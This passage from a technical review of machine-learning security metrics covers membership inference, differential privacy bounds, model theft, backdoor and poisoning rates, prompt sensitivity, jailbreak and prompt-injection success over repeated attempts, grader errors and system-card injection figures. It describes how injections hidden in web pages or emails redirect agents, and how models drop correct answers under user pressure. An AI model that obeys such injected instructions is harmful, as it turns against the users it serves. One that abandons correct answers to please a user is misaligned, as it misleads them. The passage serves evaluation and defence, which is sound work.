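$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

5. Answer "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the target model is 99.8% confident about an unusual scan, a score of about 6.2. Shadow models trained on the scan average 6 and those trained without it average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The score is then more than 160 times as likely if the scan was in the training data. The simple attack would treat an easy scan with the same confidence identically, but if the averages for that scan are 6.5 and 6.2, the ratio is only 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way.

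According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test finds the most members possible at a given false-alarm rate. LiRA only approximates this test because it reduces the model to one score and assumes the scores are normally distributed.

### Why average accuracy hides serious leaks

Carlini, Chien and their co-authors compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but in a database of 100,000 people the first exposes 100 with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

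They recommend fixing a very low false positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, and reporting the true positive rate, the share of members it correctly flags. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two kinds of score gave very different pictures:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An attack that targets only outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
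| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

With 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms. At that rate, LiRA finds about 2,100 of the 25,000 members, while random guessing would find 25.

Another common summary is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, which averages over all thresholds. More than half of the area usually comes from false positive rates above 50%, where a positive result is weak evidence that a record was in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives an example in which the area ranks two attacks in the wrong order. The loss-threshold attack had an area of 60% and a version of LiRA that needs less compute had 56%, but at a 0.1% false positive rate the loss-threshold attack found 0.1% of members and the LiRA version found 3.3%.

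### Rare members and unstable results

The low false positive rate has a weakness of its own. As *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out, it ignores how rare members usually are. If a share π of the candidates are members, the precision of the attack, meaning the share of flagged records that really are members, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, TPR}{\pi\, TPR + (1 - \pi)\, FPR}$$

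With LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% and false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision is 99% if half of the candidates are members of the training set, but only 46% if one in a hundred is.

Jebreel and Sánchez also found that LiRA does much worse against models that overfit less. They added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied image changes during training, and then switched to a different network pretrained on ImageNet. The precision figures are for a stricter target of 0.001% false positives, with thresholds that the attacker sets using only shadow models.

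| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Precision if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 67% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49% |

Accuracy and privacy improved together here. The 0.001% false-alarm target is too strict for data of this size. Each model has about 25,000 non-members, so the target allows only 0.25 false alarms per model, which is too few to measure on a single model.

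The records LiRA flags also change from one training run to the next. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, it flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 of them (7.6%) every time. Its ranking of images from most to least exposed was steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. An operator can reasonably use LiRA to find the most exposed part of a data set, but records it doesn't flag may still be exposed.

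As with evasion, a failed attack may mean only that the test was weak. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a method that raises the true positive rate by over 25% at low false positive rates. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) want testers to state a detection limit, the smallest leak their method would reliably detect. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, a tester who checks 1,000 training records should expect one flag by chance. Even three flags would not be unusual, so a leak that exposes two people could easily go unnoticed.

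Draft European guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, cover AI models and require the risk to be insignificant for every individual, but a rate averaged over thousands of records is weak evidence about the risk to any one person.

### Differential privacy as an upper bound

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against any attack. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

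$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here ε limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The perturbation budget, which limits the size of a change to an input, is also written ε but is unrelated. A lower privacy ε better protects the people in the data, whereas a lower perturbation budget only makes a test easier to pass.

The definition limits every membership attack, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains:

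$$TPR \le e^{\epsilon}\, FPR + \delta$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an attack can find at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, 2.0% if ε is 3, and 15% if ε is 5. If ε is 8, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which offers no useful protection at that rate.

An auditor can also use the formula to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. An attack that finds 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate shows that ε is at least ln(84), or about 4.4, so a supplier who claims an ε of 1 for that training procedure must be wrong. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) makes this estimate more conservative by using the lower confidence limit of the true positive rate and the upper limit of the false positive rate. The true leakage lies between the attack's lower bound and the proof's upper bound, much as robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under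 attack.

An ε also cannot be interpreted unless the supplier states what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single scans with an ε of 1, a patient with ten scans in the data is covered by an ε of 10. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official US guidance for organisations that need to check such claims.

### Leakage across architectures

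In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (May 2026) tested attacks on models that differed in data, architecture and training method. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results. The modified-entropy attack uses a score based on the model's predicted probabilities, with a separate threshold for each class. RMIA is related to LiRA and compares pairs of records.

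| Architecture | Gap between training and test accuracy (points) | Average accuracy, modified entropy | Members found by RMIA at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | 16.2 | 65.2% | 0.8% |
| Swin-T | 13.6 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-11 | 38.0 | 82.0% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.6 | 82.0% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.1 | 83.9% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 38.0 | 82.3% | 4.3% |

Average leakage follows the accuracy gap, a measure of overfitting, more closely than it follows the type of network. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have different designs but similar gaps and similar leakage. Swin-T, a small vision transformer, appears to leak less, but it was the only network to start from ImageNet weights, so the comparison doesn't show that transformers leak less in general. The gap doesn't fully explain the differences in leakage, since ResNet-50 leaks less than half as much as VGG-11 at the low false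 positive rate.

The choice of attack also affects the results. LiRA identified only 2.5% of members on ResNet-18, but Chen and colleagues ran it with five shadow models instead of hundreds. Their modified-entropy attack may look stronger than it is at low false positive rates, because they tuned its thresholds on the true membership labels. If a class has 50 non-members, a threshold just above the highest non-member score flags about 2% of members by chance.

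They also tested DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, which limits each record's gradient and adds noise. RMIA's true positive rate fell from 9.4% to 0.14%. They do not state ε, so readers cannot compare this result with the guaranteed limit. The private model was also more accurate on test data than the ordinary one (67.7% against 62.3%), although the noise normally reduces accuracy. The noise may have been too weak to provide much of a guarantee.

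### Accuracy and fidelity of a stolen model

To steal a model, an attacker sends it inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The copy's accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. Its fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original f, right or wrong:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

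Suppose the original model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. One copy labels 88 correctly but agrees with the original on only 80, because it makes different mistakes. Another labels 82 correctly and agrees with the original on 92, including all ten of the original's errors. The first copy is the better product for a competitor to sell, but the second is probably the better substitute for the original when preparing adversarial examples.

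Testers should report both figures with the number of queries, ideally as a curve, because almost any model becomes easier to copy with more answers. They count queries in different ways. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) reports thefts that use 1,000 images, but the attacker trains the copy for 100 rounds and queries the original again with altered versions of the images in each round, so the attack needs about 100,000 answers. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, it takes 100 days instead of one.

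A copy's accuracy also overstates the theft if the attacker could have trained a nearly equally accurate model without access to the original. In these tests, the attacker has images from the same source as the original's training data. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would train a second model on the same images with labels from another source, such as human annotators, and count only the difference in accuracy between the copy and this second model as stolen.

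### Backdoor success and the cost of poisoning

Three numbers describe a poisoning attack:

- The backdoor success rate is the share of inputs with the attacker's trigger that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants. Testers should leave out inputs that already belong to that class, or a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a balanced ten-class task.
- The loss of clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary inputs of a model trained on clean data, minus that of the poisoned model.
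- The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker must control.

The significance of a loss in clean accuracy depends on the attacker's goal. A saboteur wants a large loss, but someone planting a backdoor wants almost none, so that the operator won't notice. If poisoning lowers a sign-reading model's clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.8% but makes it misread 95% of signs with a certain sticker, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem.

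*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), reports that studies usually assume the attacker controls less than 30% of the data. Schröder and Breier's road-sign backdoor used half of the training images, well above that share. Attacks on some older models need far less. In one that the survey describes, a single poisoned example raised a support vector machine's error on handwritten digits to 15–20%.

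Chen and colleagues provide a recent measurement of how label errors affect a ResNet-18. They gave random wrong labels to part of the CIFAR-100 training data:

| Share of labels changed | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 62.3% | 61.9% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 14.0% |

These errors are random, so an attacker who chooses which labels to change could do at least as much damage with the same share. The errors also affected privacy. With 10% of labels wrong, the modified-entropy attack's average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.5%, probably because the network had to memorise records that fit no pattern. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA found more members and RMIA found fewer.

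Operators cannot compute the backdoor success rate without knowing the trigger. The rate measures how well a known attack works, so it cannot show whether a supplier's model is clean. Copying a model by training another on its answers doesn't remove the risk, since Liu and colleagues cite studies in which a backdoor passed to the copy.

### Three threats measured on the same models

Most studies measure one threat at a time. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the same image classifiers for data leakage, resistance to altered inputs and vulnerability to theft, to find out whether training with fewer resources makes models less secure. They compared the models in pairs, adjusting the amount of training data so that both models in a pair had nearly the same accuracy, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

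In one set of pairs, one model trained on a small number of the most useful images and the other on a larger number of the least useful. The models trained on fewer images did worse on all three tests. For example, on PubFig83, a set of celebrity faces, leakage under a modified-entropy attack rose from 0.32% to 1.51% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

In the other set, the pre-trained model started from public ImageNet weights and needed fewer new images than a model trained from scratch. The table lists the result for the model trained from scratch first and the pre-trained one second. Liu and colleagues measured resistance by running 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and counting the steps at which the model was still correct.

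| Data and network | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Correct steps out of 40 | Fidelity of a copy trained from scratch | Fidelity of a copy that starts from the public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05% → 0.21% | 3.6 → 1.0 | 75% → 67% | 76% → 79% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny | 0.11% → 0.54% | 3.2 → 0.1 | 45% → 44% | 54% → 65% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.14% → 0.67% | 14.0 → 3.6 | 38% → 31% | 38% → 53% |
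| PubFig83, ResNet-18 | 0.01% → 0.37% | 1.8 → 0.4 | 36% → 18% | 30% → 53% |

Pre-training increased data leakage and reduced resistance to attack in every pair. It made the models harder to copy for an attacker starting from scratch, but easier for one starting from the same public weights. The second attacker is more realistic, since anyone can download those weights.

The evidence on attack resistance is fairly consistent, although all of these models are fragile. Even the better CIFAR-10 models usually fail early in the attack, in which each step moves a pixel by at most a twentieth of the budget.

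The evidence on leakage is much weaker. Random guessing finds 0.1% of members at this false positive rate, and several of the models trained from scratch are at or below that level. The pre-trained Swin-Tiny had only 180 training images, so 0.54% of them is about one image. Small samples also weaken a comparison of two language models for mathematics. The model with simpler training leaked 1.77% and the other 0.89%, which is six examples and three examples, respectively, with 339 in each group.

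Liu and colleagues' leakage result also seems to contradict two other studies, one by Jebreel and Sánchez and one by Chen and colleagues, which found that pre-trained models leak less. The results probably differ because those two studies kept the training data the same and let accuracy improve, whereas Liu and colleagues cut the data until accuracy matched, in the most extreme case from 28,000 images to 180. A network that sees very few images many times has more opportunity to memorise each one. Pre-training therefore probably reduces leakage if the developer keeps all the data, but may increase it for the people still in the training set if the developer uses the accuracy gain to collect less.

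### Why one security score is not enough

These results are hard to combine into a single security score because doing so requires assuming a particular attacker. For Tiny ImageNet, pre-training lowers the fidelity of a stolen copy by 7 points or raises it by 15, depending on the attacker's starting point.

Like Schröder and Breier's figures for effort, these results have no common unit, and their importance depends on the use. Leakage may matter most to a hospital, and theft to a company that sells access to its model. If a public agency trains a sign reader on public photographs and gives it away, neither matters much, but resistance to altered signs does. Weighting the results by likelihood and damage is more defensible, but requires estimates that none of these tests provide.

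Setting a separate pass mark for each threat, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know, avoids both problems. It also prevents a good result on one threat from offsetting a bad result on another. The pass marks still cover only the threats that someone tested. Liu and colleagues did not test for poisoning, although every fine-tuned model in their study started from weights that someone else had trained.

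## Prompt sensitivity and attack resistance in language models

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and generates a reply. Many current models also accept images. Organisations use them to answer questions and to run agents, which are programs that read web pages or emails and act on what they find. Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. The answer can also change when the same prompt is repeated, because most models generate text partly at random.

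### Why pixel norms do not fit text

Edit distance is the nearest thing to a norm for text. It counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, but it is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "give 5 mg" to "give 50 mg" takes one edit and multiplies the dose by ten. "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" and "Does penicillin cause this person an allergic reaction?" mean the same but differ by dozens of edits. A limit of two edits would therefore allow the dose change, even though it should alter the model's answer, and rule out the rephrased question.

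Gradients can still be computed for text, because the model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope, to explain why prompts with the same meaning produce different outputs. But most points between two words in this numerical space don't correspond to any word, so a safe distance measured there is hard to translate into anything a user might type.

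Testers therefore usually replace the norm with a set of prompts that they judge to be equivalent. Equivalence is hard to judge. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of closely related prompts and, in their own audit, rejected 115 of 251 groups for faults such as ambiguity, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task.

### Spread, agreement and repeated success

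The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy across equivalent wordings:

$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$$

where A_j is the model's accuracy with wording j. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 result in which changes of format alone, such as spacing and separators, produced a spread of up to 76 percentage points. Other work from that year found that rewording could change which model came first.

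Testing another wording can increase the spread in scores but never reduce it, so the spread means little unless the number of wordings tested is also reported. The worst score is often more relevant than the spread, since an operator cannot choose how users phrase their questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark on which even strong models did much worse with their worst wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

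As with corrupted images, accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in 13 models, rewording prompts usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, but the share of questions that switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

Two other measures use repeated runs of the same prompt. If a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, agreement is the share of pairs of runs that are both right or both wrong:

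$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\binom{c}{2} + \binom{n-c}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

The stricter measure, written pass^k, estimates the probability that k runs are all correct:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The tester averages both over all questions. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models interpret changes on land in satellite images, reports how often each model was right when it answered 226 questions three times. Its counts give these results:

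| Model | Accuracy on one run | Agreement | Right all three times | Wrong all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 94.7% | 77.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 89.4% | 72.6% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 68.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 84.4% | 19.5% | 57.1% |

The first three models are almost equally accurate, but GPT-6 Astra is right every time on 20 more questions than DeepSeek Flash. Agreement alone is misleading. Qwen 3.7 Flash's agreement score is nearly as high as DeepSeek Flash's, mainly because it is consistently wrong.

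The best choice among the first three models depends on how the operator uses it. For a single run, GPT-6 Astra is the most predictable. If the operator can run the model three times and take the majority answer, DeepSeek Flash gets at least 190 questions right and GPT-6 Astra at least 183. Voting can correct mistakes a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes consistently.

### Humanity's First Exam

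Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested language models using both repeated runs and changes of wording. Their exam has 544 short prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants. For one prompt, the models had to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

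The main score for a family is the product of pass^4 for its four prompts, which estimates the chance that all 16 answers, four per prompt, are correct. Suppose a model answers three prompts correctly in all six tries and the fourth in five of six. Its accuracy on a single try is 96%, but its family score is only 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the fourth prompt's six answers exclude the mistake.

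| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

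The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Some drop is inevitable with a test this strict. If Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes were independent, it would be right all 16 times in only 49% of families. The actual figure is 80.5% because its mistakes cluster on particular prompts.

Different prompts in a family behave much more like independent trials than repeated runs of the same prompt do. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 for a single prompt is 93.8%. Four independent prompts at that level would have a combined score of 77.4%, which is close to the actual score. A tester with a limited budget will therefore probably find more faults by trying new wordings than by repeating the same prompt.

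The score also depends on how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Reducing the amount of reasoning from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual tasks. Across all the models, visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

The exam's percentages do not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had failed on it. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test were released after prompt collection ended. Kelly and colleagues also count refusals as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. In a hospital, a refusal may be much less harmful than a wrong answer, so an operator should count the two separately.

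The exam also does not show that people are more reliable. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that fewer than three of four people could solve. They attributed the remaining mistakes to human error rather than faulty prompts, but a reliability test is supposed to count such errors. No one tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts.

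### Attack success after k attempts

Security tests for language models mostly cover two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give a response it would normally refuse. A prompt injection puts malicious instructions in the model's input, often hidden in a web page or email that an agent reads while working for a user.

Besides the attack success rate per attempt, testers report the rate after k attempts, which is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, where a target is a forbidden request or a test scenario. If every attempt has the same independent chance p,

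$$ASR_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A rate of 1% per attempt then becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 attempts.

Real attacks on the same target are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what independent attempts would have produced.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
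|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The main reason for the gap is probably that some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, an attack always works on one target in 100 and never on the rest. The average success rate is then 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. If targets differ and the attacker repeats the same kind of attempt, the formula overstates the success rate. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

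*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences by drawing each request's success probability θ from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The parameters α and β set the curve's shape, and the average success rate is α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is 1%, but attacks succeed within 100 attempts on only about 22% of requests. The simple formula still applies if each attempt goes to a fresh, randomly chosen target, so an attacker who needs just one success among 100 such targets has a 63% chance.

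Some researchers use such curves to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law behind these predictions and attributes part of the apparent pattern to the limited size of the data sets. For an important system, it is safer to run as many attempts as a realistic attacker could make.

### Errors by automated graders

Few testers can read every response, so a program usually decides whether each attack succeeded. The choice of program can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack, which involved translation, had a success rate of 96.0% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the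 response was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

The graders differed in more than strictness. A third grader, a trained classifier, found no successes for another attack, while the language model found 56 in 150. The graders may have been measuring different things, and their error rates cannot be known without human labels.

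Repeated attempts make a false alarm on each request more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a test with 100 attempts per request will report success on about 63% of requests even if the model refuses every time. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an older model, Llama 2, answered each request 100 times with no attack. The phrase-matching grader reported success on 100% of requests and the language-model grader on 50%, and some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant.

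Consistency scores magnify the effect of wrongly rejecting correct answers, because one such error can fail a whole family of prompts. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers marked wrong in their exam, and it judged only 3% of them to be possibly correct. The share could be higher for the best models. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures occur on prompts that it gets wrong every time, which could reflect a real weakness in the model or a mistake in the answer key.

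Language models used as graders are also sensitive to prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines differences as slight as "You are an expert evaluator" versus "Act as a judge". A tester should therefore keep the grader's instructions constant and have people label a sample of responses to measure its error rates. If the grader flags 1% of harmless responses and misses 10% of harmful ones, and it flags 3% of all responses, the true rate of harmful responses is about (3 − 1)/(100 − 1 − 10), or 2.2%.

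### Prompt-injection figures in system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. These are some of the figures for prompt injection that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026:

| Model | What the test covered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | Success over 200 attempts | 0% |
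| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success after 1 attempt; after 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Success after 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | Successful attempts | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | Successful attempts | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | Successful attempts | About 0.05% |
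| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material that the model reads | Successful attempts, averaged | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Attack success rate | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also covered the Opus 4.8 results. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

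The two companies' figures are not comparable because their tests differ in the attacks, the number of attempts and the software around the model. Whether a higher score is better can also vary. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used a robustness score, for which higher is better, and covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The figures of 3.77% and 2.0% therefore do not show that Opus 5 is about twice as secure as GPT-5.6 Sol.

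Results for a single model vary just as widely. Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% in a browser without safeguards, 0.5% with them and 5.5% on Gray Swan's test. Operators who use the model through different software may not have the same safeguards, so the 31.5% figure could be more relevant to them.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the test stays the same. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5's improvement partly on a new benchmark, so older published scores cannot show the whole trend for that model.

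Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.3%. This limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the operator will face, which is almost certainly untrue because real attackers adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

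To compare suppliers, an operator needs an outside tester to run the same attacks on each model, with the same number of attempts, in the software the operator will use. Gray Swan's tests come closest to this. In the one that included Opus 4.5, attacks on rival models had success rates as high as 92%. But the tests measure how often attacks succeed in the tester's scenarios, not the chance of a breach in use.

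### Time to inconsistency

Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long models keep to a correct answer while a user presses them to change it. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. After a correct first answer, each model received up to eight scripted follow-ups, including expressions of doubt, rudeness and appeals to supposed experts. The data cover 36,951 turns.

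Li and colleagues apply survival analysis to conversations, as Meyers and colleagues did to attack times, but measure time in turns instead of seconds. A conversation fails at the first incorrect answer. In a held-out set of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average at follow-up 5.7.

They compared accelerated failure time models with Cox models, in which each feature multiplies the hazard by a constant, and a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The best accelerated failure time models had a concordance of 0.874, slightly better than the Cox models' 0.861 to 0.868 and the forest's 0.845. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, were about 0.18, much lower than the Cox models' 0.34.

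The Brier scores look unreliable. The Cox models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always predicting a 50% chance of survival. One accelerated model scored 0.000 at the eighth turn, which would require almost perfect predictions of which conversations survived. Perhaps the scoring left out the survivors, or the model's inputs revealed how long each conversation had lasted.

Li and colleagues' main finding is that a sharp change in meaning from one prompt to the next was associated with earlier failure. They measured this change, called semantic drift, by converting each prompt into a vector and computing one minus the cosine of the angle between consecutive vectors. For GPT-4o, the estimated hazard ratio was about 4.7. However, the follow-up prompts came from fixed scripts, and the survival models did not include the type of pressure as a feature, so a sharp change may just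 indicate that a more persuasive script came next.

The paper also reports that total drift over a conversation is protective, with survival 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. This result is doubtful because total drift is a sum over turns, so longer conversations have more time to accumulate it. The paper also gives a median survival of only 4.2 turns for the quarter of conversations with the most total drift, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones, which suggests the opposite.

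A more practical result is a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns:

$$\text{risk}(t) = 1 - \frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)}$$

where S(t) is the predicted probability of surviving beyond turn t. It gave a warning before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that survived. A simple threshold on drift caught 62%, with false alarms in 32%. These rates look less impressive where failures are rare. If only 5% of conversations would fail, about five in six of those that the monitor flagged would be false alarms.

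### Security failure or sensitivity failure

Whether giving in to pressure is a security failure depends on who applies the pressure and what they gain. If a worried patient asks "Are you sure?" and a medical assistant drops a correct answer, the model is too sensitive to words that contain no new evidence, but nobody has attacked it. If a customer uses the same words to get a refund that the rules forbid, the same weakness is a security failure.

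The test by Li and colleagues is better evidence about sensitivity than about security, although they describe its follow-ups as adversarial. Its fixed scripts do not adapt to the model's replies as a determined attacker would. To measure security, a tester would have to specify the attacker's goal, let the attacker adapt, and count the turns until the attack succeeds.

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test, but it would also keep a wrong answer after a nurse pointed out the mistake. A fairer test would include conversations in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user offers a valid correction, and would measure how often the model accepts the correction.

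## Comparing the measures across architectures

For images, an operator's main choices of architecture are convolutional networks, which apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Robustness scores may not show which architecture is safer, because each score belongs to one trained model, and two models usually differ in more than their architecture.

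Swin-B, a transformer, can be slightly more robust than ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, or much less robust, depending on which research group trained it. Wang and colleagues, who proposed structural gradient alignment, list AutoAttack results for both models on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt-B has a robust accuracy of 54.5%, while two versions of Swin-B from different groups have 56.2% and 38.3%.

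### How training can reverse a ranking

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million. Both classified about 77% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Bai and colleagues then pasted four textured patches, optimised to cause mistakes, onto each photograph. Together, the patches covered at most a tenth of the image.

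| Model | Changes to the training images | Accuracy under the patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None of the three methods used for DeiT-S | 19.7% |
| DeiT-S | RandAug, MixUp and CutMix | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and CutMix | 52.4% |

The first two rows suggest that transformers resist patches far better, but the third shows the opposite. CutMix replaces part of one training image with a piece of another, which probably teaches a network to cope with foreign patches. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%.

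After adversarial training, ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 26.4% under AutoAttack, which makes small changes to every pixel, and DeiT-S had 35.5%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU units with GELU, a smoother function that DeiT-S already used, and ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%. The transformer's nine-point lead came from its activation function, which convolutional networks can also use.

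### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison has to control at least the following:

- The training data, including any pre-training. A network that has seen 14 times as many photographs has an advantage that has nothing to do with its design.
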